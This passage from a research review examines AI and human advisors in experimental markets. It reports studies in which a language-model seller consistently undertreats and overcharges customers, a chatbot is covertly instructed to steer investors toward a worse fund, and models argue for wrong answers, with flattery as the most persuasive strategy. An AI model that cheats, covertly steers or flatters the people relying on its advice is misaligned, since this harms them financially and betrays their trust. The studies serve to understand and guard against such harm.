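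| Seller and customer | Rule | Customers who visited | Efficiency | Customers' income per group | Sellers' income per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human and human | None | 66% | 0.61 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| | Verifiability | 66% | 0.65 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| | Liability | 78% | 0.84 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Model and human | None | 44% | 0.37 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| | Verifiability | about half | 0.39 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
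| | Liability | 78% | 0.84 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| Model and model | None | 0% | 0.27 | 6.4 | 0 |
| | Verifiability | 0% | 0.27 | 6.4 | 0 |
| | Liability | 100% | 1.00 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

(The incomes in the human groups add up to less than their efficiency would imply for full groups of four. Erlei notes that group sizes varied, so efficiency is the safer basis for comparing human sellers with the model.)

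The theory predicts that, without any rule, every customer visits a seller and the market reaches an efficiency of 0.50. In the human market, a third of the customers stayed away, yet efficiency was 0.61 because most sellers were honest. Only 15 to 20 per cent chose to overcharge, although it would have cost them nothing, and about 70 per cent did not plan to cheat any of their four possible customers. A visit creates an average value of 6 if the seller is honest and 3 if the seller is dishonest, so a market with fewer visits to mostly honest sellers can be more efficient than one in which every customer visits a dishonest seller.

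Trust also mattered. At the prices the human sellers posted, a customer who expected sellers to be purely self-interested would usually have stayed away. Two thirds of customers came anyway, and most of them met a seller who treated them fairly. Erlei attributes this to social preferences, meaning that people care about others' earnings as well as their own. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to real garages and surgeries, because the stakes in the experiment were small and only people who passed a comprehension quiz could take part. Erlei notes that research outside the laboratory, some of which used undercover customers, has found that sellers regularly cheat in car repair, medicine and taxi services.

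Verifiability helped people little. Most human sellers chose prices that gave them no reason to cheat, but a third of customers still stayed away. The rule works only if customers can infer from a seller's two markups that the seller will be honest, and trust that inference.

### When a language model is the seller

The model behaved much more like the seller in the theory. It always gave the cheap treatment unless it was liable. Without any rule it charged 5, so a customer could expect to get 5 − 5 = 0 from a visit, compared with 1.6 from staying away. Still, 44 per cent of the human customers visited. In another version, Erlei gave the model data on 300 decisions by customers in the human market. The model then charged 7, so a visit lost the customer 2 on average, and 47 per cent visited.

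Four customers who all stay away earn 6.4 together. Erlei ran the model with no extra data, with the human data, and with data from markets made up entirely of models. In all three versions, customers earned less than 6.4 both under verifiability and without any rule, so they would have done better if nobody had followed the advice.

With the human data, under verifiability, the model copied the human habit of equal markups and charged 4 and 8. Customers took this as a sign of honesty, and the share who visited rose from about half to two thirds. Honest treatment would have cost the model nothing, and most people in that position were honest, but the model still gave everyone the cheap treatment. The higher adherence left customers poorer, with their income per group falling from 5.2 to 4.8.

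Sellers still had good reason to use the model. After adjusting for the mix of problems, Erlei estimates that, with no rule, a group's customers earned 4.5 less with the model than with human sellers, while the sellers earned 1.2 more. Under liability, the customers earned 3.3 less and the sellers 6.6 more, and their combined earnings did not change significantly.

When models played both sides, no customer visited a seller without liability. Customers were sensible to avoid the profit-seeking sellers. But Erlei also tested sellers he had instructed to maximise the two parties' total income. Under verifiability, these sellers set equal markups and treated every problem correctly, and still no customer came. Judging them by adherence would therefore miss that their offer was good, just as it would miss that the offer was bad in the market with human customers, where adherence was high.

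These results come from one model, which Erlei chose in 2024 because the others he tried could not follow the game. He also reports that the prices it set depended somewhat on the wording of the instructions. Later models may set different prices. The incentive to use such a seller depends less on the exact prices, since it arises whenever a machine pursues profit more consistently than the person it replaces.

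### Telling customers what the model wants

In a further experiment, human sellers could hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the model, and most did. Each seller faced this choice with both a model that always maximised the seller's own profit and one whose objective the seller could choose. Of those who handed their decisions to the second model, a small majority picked an objective that took the customer into account, usually the parties' total income. Erlei then told some of the 610 customers each model's objective and left the rest to guess. Without any rule on treatment or billing, the results were as follows.

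| Model's objective | Did customers know it? | Customers who visited | Average customer income | Average seller income | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by the seller | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| Chosen by the seller | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| Always the seller's profit | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| Always the seller's profit | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.51 |

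Disclosure helped customers in both cases, but it raised adherence in one and lowered it in the other. When sellers could choose the objective, disclosure raised the share of customers who chose a model that maximised total income from 20 to 58 per cent, and cut the share who chose a profit-seeking one from 53 to 11 per cent. When every model was profit-seeking, disclosure led customers to stay away or go to the remaining human sellers, and those customers were better off. With the objective hidden, 70 per cent of customers visited a seller, and the average customer ended up with 1.2, less than she would have had by staying at home.

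The effect was large, though smaller than that of liability. It also depended on the experimenter's guarantee that the disclosed objective was the true one, and such guarantees are rare in real markets. Erlei points out that without one, every seller would claim to be considerate and customers would learn nothing. A stated objective also doesn't determine how a model will act. In the all-model markets, a seller instructed to care only about fairness still undertreated half of the big problems under verifiability.

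### Recommendations that are too generous on purpose

In the standard model, the seller gives the wrong treatment and hides it. Peitz and Sobolev, in *Inflated Recommendations*, prove in a theoretical model that a seller can also gain by recommending a product to people it does not suit, even when buyers know exactly how often he does so.

Suppose a shop sells a tent that costs it 75. Of 100 customers, 70 are easy to please and value any tent at 90. The other 30 are picky. This tent is worth 110 to 15 of them and 30 to the other 15, but only the shop knows which are which. The shop must charge everyone the same price.

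Suppose the shop is honest and recommends the tent only to the 15 picky customers it suits. At a price of 90 it sells 85 tents and earns 15 on each, or 1,275. Those 15 customers each gain 20, which the shop would like to capture. Raising the price to 110 would lose it the 70 others. Instead, it can also recommend the tent to 5 of the 15 picky customers it does not suit. A picky customer who gets a recommendation now has a 15 in 20 chance of a good match, so the tent is worth

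$$0.75 \times 110 + 0.25 \times 30 = 90$$

to her on average, which is just enough for her to buy. The shop sells 90 tents and earns 1,350.

All 20 picky customers follow the recommendation, and given what they know, they are right to. But 5 of them pay 90 for something worth 30 to them, so together they lose 300. The shop gains 75 by inflating its recommendations, which leaves a net welfare loss of 225. Adherence is 100 per cent under both policies, and inflating the recommendations produces more sales.

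Peitz and Sobolev find that inflating recommendations is profitable only if picky customers are a small enough share of all customers. They also model a platform that recommends products on behalf of a separate seller. In that model, a law requiring the platform to recommend honestly would never make consumers as a group worse off, but it could reduce the total benefit to consumers and firms. The platform might respond by serving only the picky customers, at a high price, leaving the others to buy through a less convenient channel.

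### AI systems of hidden quality

An advisor can also be bad without anyone deceiving the user about her particular case. Economists call a product a "lemon" when the buyer cannot see its poor quality. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions each about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it over to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. The researchers expected participants to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

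The pool contained 3, 6 or 9 lemons, and participants did not know how many. Some saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label that identified two thirds of the lemons but gave the rest the same high score as the good systems. With 6 lemons in the pool, a system picked at random was right 45 per cent of the time and one picked from those with a high score was right 65 per cent of the time, so the label turned delegation from a losing choice into a winning one.

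When participants saw the labels, they chose better systems but did not delegate significantly more or less often. Over the ten decisions of a task, the labels increased the number of correct answers by about 1.2 when the pool held 3 lemons and by 0.8 when it held 6. With 9 lemons the gain was small and not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because even high-scoring systems were then right only about a third of the time.

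People who saw no labels learned slowly, even though they found out after each decision whether it had been correct. They used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Another 30 participants faced 9 lemons but had full information, so they could identify the one good system every time. They delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions and earned roughly a fifth less than they could have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as explanations, but the experiment did not test them.

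In their review of earlier studies, the evidence on disclosure elsewhere is mixed. Hygiene ratings on restaurant doors improved kitchens and steered diners towards cleaner restaurants. Public report cards for hospitals and doctors influenced patients' choices, but also led providers to select which patients to treat. Anyone who publishes a measure has to consider how the people being measured will respond.

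### The cost of checking

Instead of relying on a label, the user could check the advice herself, for example by asking a second expert or a chatbot. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) presents a model in which cheaper checking makes the customer better off only up to a point. The seller in the model has no competitors and must solve the customer's problem once she accepts, but he may recommend an expensive treatment for a minor problem.

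In Kim's numerical example, a quarter of problems are major. Solving a major problem is worth 5 to the customer and costs the seller 4, while solving a minor one is worth 3 and costs 1. The customer hears the recommendation, decides how carefully to check it, and then accepts or refuses.

If checking is too expensive to be an option, the customer can keep the seller honest only by refusing some of his recommendations for the major treatment. He charges 3 for the minor treatment and 5 for the major one. When the problem is minor, honesty earns him 3 − 1 = 2 after his cost of 1, and a successful lie earns 5 − 1 = 4, so lying earns no more than honesty once she refuses half of the major recommendations. In equilibrium he never lies, but she still refuses half of them, and each refusal leaves a major problem unsolved. Adherence is low although the advice is perfect, and the customer gains nothing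 overall because the prices equal what the treatments are worth to her.

If checking is free, the seller cannot get away with a lie, so he recommends honestly and the customer accepts everything. No benefit is lost, but he still charges 3 and 5, and she still gains nothing. She does best when checking is neither free nor too expensive. She then checks only if the price of treatment gives her a reason to, and otherwise refuses. The seller therefore cuts the price of the major treatment, to about 4.8 in one of Kim's calculations. He also lies occasionally, since a customer who was sure of his honesty would have no reason to check. Her gain in the example is positive, but at most a few hundredths of a unit.

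Kim concludes that AI tools that make checking cheaper should help both sides, as long as checking does not become free. This conclusion is inferred from theory and depends heavily on there being only one seller. When checking is free, the customer ends up with nothing because no competitor undercuts the seller's prices. Kim leaves competition for later work. However, Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) in which online ratings improved outcomes but customers' ability to diagnose their own problem did not.

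### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Many professions require advisors to disclose conflicts of interest, on the theory that a warned user will discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this theory. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisors who had examined the jars more closely sent the participants suggestions. Some advisors earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, others when it was high.

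Advisors with a conflict of interest gave higher suggestions, and even higher ones when participants knew about the conflict. Participants discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than those of people who had received no warning. The researchers suggest that advisors may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

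Disclosure can also put pressure on the user. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) report experiments in which people trusted advice less after the advisor disclosed a conflict of interest, yet were more likely to follow it. Many were reluctant to turn the advice down because doing so would have implied that they thought the advisor was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Adherence is an especially poor guide to how users fare in such cases, because it rises as trust falls.

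Other experiments are less discouraging. In a simple advice game, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found what their title states, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisors decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisors who would have to disclose a conflict turned it down more often, so that they could report having none. In the earlier experiments the conflict was fixed, so this benefit could not arise.

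The difference between the coin jars and Erlei's markets probably has a similar source. Each participant in the jar study had one advisor and had to guess how much to discount his suggestion. Erlei's customers learned the objective of each seller's model and could choose another seller or buy nothing. A patient who learns of her surgeon's financial interests during a consultation is usually in a position closer to that of the jar participants.

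## Why do people follow advice they cannot assess?

A user who cannot assess her advisor's advice may still have a good reason to follow it if she knows he is usually right. That does not explain why people follow advisors who are usually wrong, or ignore some who are usually right. Much of the research on both mistakes uses machines as advisors. An experimenter can fix how often a machine errs, which is hard to do with a doctor.

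### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew with the computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better.

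Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying too heavily on a computer's advice. A user makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the computer did not report it, and a commission error if she follows a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, a report that compares performance on the same events with and without an aid, concludes that at least the omission errors come from having the aid, not from general complacency. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail. Whether a user is better off with it therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm results when she misses a failure.

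The students in the simulator could have caught the computer's mistakes, since those who flew by instruments alone did much better. So automation bias, in its original form, is a failure to look at available evidence. A driver whose mechanic says her brakes are worn usually has no such evidence.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) described the opposite mistake. In several of its five studies, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students would do, using the same real application data as a statistical model. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether their bonus for ten more predictions would depend on the model's accuracy or their own. The model outperformed people in every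 study, but participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence faster in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from people. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the figure of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The figure was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so both labels were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label. It was 0.37 against 0.21 for forecasts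 of song rankings, and 0.38 against 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction. The 119 academics who were asked to predict the attraction result expected people to prefer the human advice.

Both findings can hold because the studies differed in design. Logg's participants had never seen the algorithm err, whereas aversion appeared in Dietvorst's studies only after people had. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no predictions, chose the model more often than the human. Logg also compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, while most of Dietvorst's participants chose between an algorithm and themselves, and people tend to overrate their own judgement. Appreciation weakened when Logg and colleagues offered that choice. Overrating one's own judgement can't fully explain the aversion, though, since Dietvorst also found it when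 the alternative was another participant. The studies also differed in how participants could use the advice. Logg's could move part of the way towards it, but Dietvorst's had to hand over all ten predictions or none.

Neither result shows that people follow machines too much. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, and participants in both of Logg's groups would have done better to adopt the advice outright. Those who "appreciated" the algorithm relied on the advice more than the other group did, but still too little.

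### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

To test whether people can tell good advice from bad, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) supplied both kinds for a choice between two funds that tracked the same fictitious share index. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. One fund took 2 units from every payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while the other took 6 units from every payment and 3 per cent of the final value.

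An investor who pays in 45 units at a time does better with the first fund, because (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. At 100 units the second fund is better, by 91.2 to 89.2, and the two are equal at about 67 units. The index multiplies both figures equally, so the worse fund returns less whatever the market does. The researchers could therefore call a choice wrong without knowing how an investor felt about risk.

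The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had information on the fees and the amount invested. When the researchers simply asked it in a separate test which fund was better, it was right 99 per cent of the time. In the experiment, they instructed it to promote one of the two funds, drawn at random, and did not tell the investors. Some investors learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose, but not which fund would earn the bonus. Others got advice from a human participant who earned a commission on one of the funds. The last column of the table shows the average of the two cases, which is the expected result for an advisor who promotes each fund equally often.

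| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 63.7% |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Chatbot provided by the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 62.6% |
| Human participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 64.5% |

By the same average, investors followed the neutral chatbot 76 per cent of the time, but they chose no better than people without advice. Learning about the bank's interest made no significant difference. Investors who did not know which fund the bank preferred could not tell which way to correct for its interest, which makes this result less surprising.

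The investors had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Without advice, 36.3 per cent would have chosen the worse fund. The neutral chatbot's good advice moved about 65 per cent of that group to the better fund, while its bad advice moved 46 per cent of those who would have chosen well to the worse one. (Both figures assume that advice never drove anyone away from the fund it promoted.) For human advisors, the same calculation gives 45 and 23 per cent. The gap is about 20 percentage points in both cases, so people seem to have told good advice from bad about equally well with either advisor, but followed more of the chatbot's advice of both kinds. In an exploratory group, professional financial advisors came closer to the chatbot's influence but did not match it.

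### Advisors who are mostly wrong

The advisor in the fund experiment was competent but had instructions to mislead. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested advisors of different competence. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. For each of five transcripts, they guessed which one, saw an AI's guess, and then kept their own or switched. Depending on the group, the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

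People with the best advisor became more accurate, and they relied on it about as much whether or not they knew its accuracy. People who had the worst advisor without knowing its accuracy became less accurate than they had been alone, while those who knew its accuracy did not. The middling advisor did not improve participants' accuracy, even when they knew how good it was. The result for the worst advisor is harder to interpret because the researchers built it by selecting transcripts that GPT-4 had mostly got wrong, and participants' own first guesses on these transcripts were also worse than chance.

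People given bad advice can usually choose not to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about visual details of films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

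In three further experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the last experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
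| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

On these figures, a participant with money at stake would lose about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it. Because the AI lowered the number of right answers, some participants must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

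One of the money experiments also asked how confident people were. Without stakes, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 100 when the AI was available. With stakes, it rose from 37.7 to 73.5. These numbers suggest that people erred more in what they believed about the answer than in deciding to give one. Someone who is 74 per cent sure should take a bet that makes money on average when the chance of being right is above one half. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know that, and a person whose chatbot is usually right about other things might reasonably have trusted this one. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct. They also found that some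 newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so the experiments measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often they will meet them.

### Paying for advice

How much people will pay for advice also indicates how good they think it is. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) showed students in Osaka charts of a year's share prices and asked them to forecast the price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, with one point deducted for each percentage point of error. After making ten forecasts, each student could revise them with help from one source, which was an algorithm, financial analysts or other students. The students named the most they would pay for a forecast from that source. For each question, the researchers then drew a random price and sold the forecast only if that price was no higher than the student's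 maximum, so students could not gain by misstating what they would pay.

| Source of the forecasts | Average maximum price | Points gained from better forecasts, when bought | Net change after paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 4.97 | 0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | 0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 1.21 | −1.43 |

The advice with the higher price brought the smaller gain, although the difference between the first two prices is only marginally significant (p = 0.095). In the algorithm group, participants improved more on the questions where they did not get the advice (by 0.50 points) than on those where they did. Buyers moved about 80 per cent of the way towards forecasts from the algorithm or the analysts, and 57 per cent of the way towards those from other students. How much people were willing to pay was not significantly related to how far they then moved. Share prices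 are an extreme case, because standard financial theory implies that no forecast from a chart is worth buying.

In a second experiment, participants could change their maximum price repeatedly and saw detailed feedback, including their net gain or loss. They still overpaid, especially for the algorithm. They adjusted their price mainly according to whether their forecasts had improved, and gave too little weight to whether the improvement had covered the cost.

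Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested whether buyers notice clues about an advisor's quality before they can see any results. The 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar, which in one version held 7 green balls and 3 blue ones. A computerised advisor gave them hints. It was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective advisor was right half the time. The first hint was free, and participants could buy a second from the same advisor, about a new ball, for 5 points. A right guess earned 500 points.

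The first hint is evidence about whether the advisor is perfect or defective. A perfect advisor says "green" 70 per cent of the time and a defective one 50 per cent, so the chance that the advisor is perfect rises to 58 per cent after "green" and falls to 38 per cent after "blue". An advisor who has said "blue" will be right about the next ball 69 per cent of the time (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.5). Always guessing green is right 70 per cent of the time, so the second hint is worthless after "blue". After "green", it is worth about 46 points. Participants should therefore always buy the second hint after "green" and never after "blue", but they bought it about half the time, whatever the first hint had been. When asked, about half of the participants did not change their view of the advisor, though the researchers did not pay for accurate answers to that question.

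In a version with 6 green balls, the second hint was worth at least 61 points in either case, but participants bought it only 55 per cent of the time. Because they were insensitive to the quality of advice, people bought worthless hints and also turned down hints worth more than their price. Most participants followed a hint once they had it.

### Separating the causes

People follow advice they cannot assess partly because they already believe in the machine. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be, and attribute excessive reliance on poor advisors entirely to the gap between that expectation and the AI's actual performance. The students in Hanaki's study were likewise willing to pay the most for the algorithm before they had seen any of its results. A detailed description of the algorithm or the analysts did not significantly raise what people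 would pay, so the belief does not seem to come from sales language.

Most of the evidence that fluent wording matters comes from comparing conversations with bare answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. A live conversation persuaded people much more than a static message that only named the answer. In another experiment, participants accepted the model's position 83 per cent of the time and a human advisor's 65 per cent. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

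Greubel and colleagues examined their transcripts to explain the chatbot's advantage. The chatbot and the human advisors exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors and used similar arguments. Ratings of how persuasive each conversation was accounted for a considerable share of that advantage. However, GPT-5 mini produced these ratings and had also written the chatbot's messages, so it may have favoured its own style. Persuasive wording also isn't necessary for people to follow advice, since participants in the lie-detection experiment switched to a bad advisor after seeing only its guess.

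The evidence on missing feedback is stronger because researchers varied feedback directly. Jones and colleagues made some models argue for the right answer in each of the first four conversations and others for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful models 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they trusted the helpful models 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful ones 48 per cent, and the researchers conclude that the two kinds of model were equally persuasive. Unlike in the dot-guessing experiment, feedback is unlikely to have made people better at the task, since the answer to one question was little help with the next, so participants must have learned about the advisor.

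Feedback is less helpful with an advisor that is sometimes right. In the first of these experiments, with 123 students, a model that had been right half the time was not significantly more persuasive than one that had always been wrong. In Dietvorst's studies, feedback made people less willing to rely on an advisor that was better than they were. A few results are enough to expose an advisor that is always wrong, whereas results from a good but imperfect one mainly show that it makes mistakes. Users still have to work out whether they would have made more.

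The role of effort in checking advice is harder to isolate. Checking the funds took two subtractions and two multiplications, but more than a third of the investors without advice chose the wrong one, so many people evidently do not do even this much arithmetic or do not know how to. Confidence may matter as much as effort. A person who is 76 per cent sure of her answer has less reason to look it up than one who is 30 per cent sure, and the film experiments show that wrong advice can raise confidence this much. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants consulted other sources, and they say they cannot separate trust in the AI from a wish to save effort or from the effect of fluent text using their data.

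The evidence on responsibility is the most mixed. A user may check less because she feels the decision now belongs to the machine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias* with professional pilots in a flight simulator. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which accountability for accuracy reduced commission errors.

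### Following too little

Underreliance is less conspicuous than overreliance, because nobody investigates an accident that good advice would have prevented if the user had not ignored it. It can be just as costly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, start from the observation that algorithms consistently forecast better than people, who often stop using them on learning that they are imperfect. In a 2003 survey of 240 firms that *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites, many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. (Firms that use algorithms may also be better run in other ways.)

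Experts can also misjudge how much to rely on advice. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Discounting the advice would have been right if their own forecasts had been better than the algorithm's.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a study of people who searched for information with a chatbot. Participants who trusted chatbots more tended to give more accurate final answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, participants more familiar with the topic also tended to be less accurate, while those who knew more about how chatbots work tended to be more accurate.

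*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Compared with the better partner alone, combinations tended to do better when the human was more accurate and worse when the AI was. We would expect this pattern if people overruled a better advisor too often and in the wrong cases. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before conversational models became the usual AI advisor, so the averages may not describe current systems.

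### Which remedies improve decisions?

Making people more sceptical in general helps only if the advice is bad often enough. In the fund experiment, ignoring the chatbot lowered an investor's chance of choosing well by 23.5 percentage points if the chatbot was promoting the better fund, and raised it by 29.3 points if it was promoting the worse one. A warning that made everyone ignore the chatbot would help only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund more than about 45 per cent of the time. If the chatbot misled one investor in ten, the warning would reduce overreliance but make investors as a group worse off.

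Telling users how accurate the advisor is affects their reliance more selectively. In the lie-detection experiment, it lowered reliance on the two weaker advisors and left reliance on the best one unchanged, as it should. It prevented the worst advisor from harming users' decisions but did not help anyone decide better than they would have alone. An overall accuracy rate shows users how much to rely on an advisor but not which pieces of advice to doubt. Someone must also have measured that rate, which is easy when researchers designed the advisor and hard when nobody learns whether the advice was right.

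Showing the system's confidence in each answer could in principle solve the first of these problems by marking individual answers as doubtful. This works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that language models tend not to express uncertainty. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tests several ways of showing confidence with answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, including correct answers with low confidence and wrong answers with high confidence. If users find high confidence as convincing on a wrong answer as on a correct one, showing it would add to the harm of the wrong answer. The study asks participants how accurate and sufficient the answers seem, but these impressions don't show whether participants would make good decisions.

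Forced reflection usually means that users must commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Participants in the lie-detection, share-price and conversation experiments all did this and still followed bad advice. It also did not clearly improve accuracy in the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy demanding thought were better at resisting persuasion, but this difference between people does not show that an interface can make someone think that way.

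Paying for accuracy had a clearer benefit in the film experiments. When advice was optional, participants with money at stake asked for it less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in one experiment). When it appeared automatically, their share of right answers doubled from 7 to 14 per cent, still only half of what people achieved without the AI. The stakes were small, and Marcoccia and colleagues do not know whether larger ones would close the gap. Many people who ask for medical or financial advice already have a great deal at stake but lack a way to find out whether the advice is right.

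Dietvorst and colleagues propose reducing underreliance by letting users adjust the algorithm's forecasts. In three studies, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. Small changes cannot make a good forecast much worse, so allowing them should improve decisions whenever the algorithm is better than its user. But the remedy does not require the algorithm to be better, and the feeling of control it gives users could also lead them to accept a bad one.

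## What happens to people who follow the advice?

Most of the experiments on misleading advice used questions with known answers, so the researchers could mark each decision right or wrong immediately. When someone asks a chatbot whether to change jobs or how to sleep better, there is no known answer, so a researcher has to check later how that person is doing to learn whether the advice helped. Comparing people who followed the advice with those who did not may not show its effect, because people choose whether to follow it, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that affect how they fare.

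### Why followers may do better anyway

A trial of a heart drug shows how large such differences can be. In 1980 the Coronary Drug Project Research Group published results for men who had survived a heart attack and then took either clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, or a placebo. Five-year death rates were nearly the same in the two groups, at 20.0 per cent with clofibrate and 20.9 per cent with the placebo. But in both groups, men who took at least 80 per cent of their capsules died less often than those who took fewer. The rates were 15.0 per cent and 24.6 per cent with clofibrate, and 15.1 per cent and 28.3 per cent with the placebo. Without the placebo figures, the difference within the clofibrate group could be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

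The placebo could not have prevented 13 deaths in every 100 men. Men who take capsules faithfully for five years probably look after themselves in other ways too, and a man whose health is failing may stop taking his capsules. The research group adjusted for 40 characteristics of the men at the start of the trial and still found a gap of 9.4 percentage points in the placebo group. Murray and Hernán re-analysed the data in 2016, taking account of how the men's health changed during the trial, and reduced the gap to about 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Researchers can sometimes correct for these differences between followers and non-followers, but they need detailed records from throughout the study, and the operator of a chatbot seldom knows even how ill its users were at the start.

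The same thing can happen with advice. Suppose 400 people ask a chatbot how to sleep better, and 300 of them (75 per cent) follow its advice. A month later, 165 of the 300 followers (55 per cent) are sleeping better, as are 35 of the other 100 (35 per cent). The followers' rate is 20 percentage points higher. But across the whole group, 200 of the 400 (50 per cent) are sleeping better. If 50 per cent of a similar group without advice also improved, offering the advice made no difference on average.

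The simplest explanation is that the unadvised group also contained about 300 people of the kind who follow advice, and that 55 per cent of them improved without it. Alternatively, everyone may have had a 50 per cent chance of improving, which the advice raised by 5 points for those who followed it and lowered by 15 points for those who ignored it, because they lay awake feeling guilty. Then 15 more of those who followed the advice would improve and 15 fewer of those who ignored it, leaving the total unchanged. The data alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

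### The effect of offering and the effect of following

Comparing the advised and unadvised groups measures the effect of offering advice. This intention-to-treat comparison counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they followed any advice. Because assignment is random, careful and careless people should be about equally common in both groups.

A user may care more about what happens if she follows the advice. With some further assumptions, researchers can estimate this for the people whom the offer moved to act:

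$$\text{effect on those moved to follow} = \frac{\text{effect of offering the advice}}{\text{uptake with the offer} - \text{uptake without it}}$$

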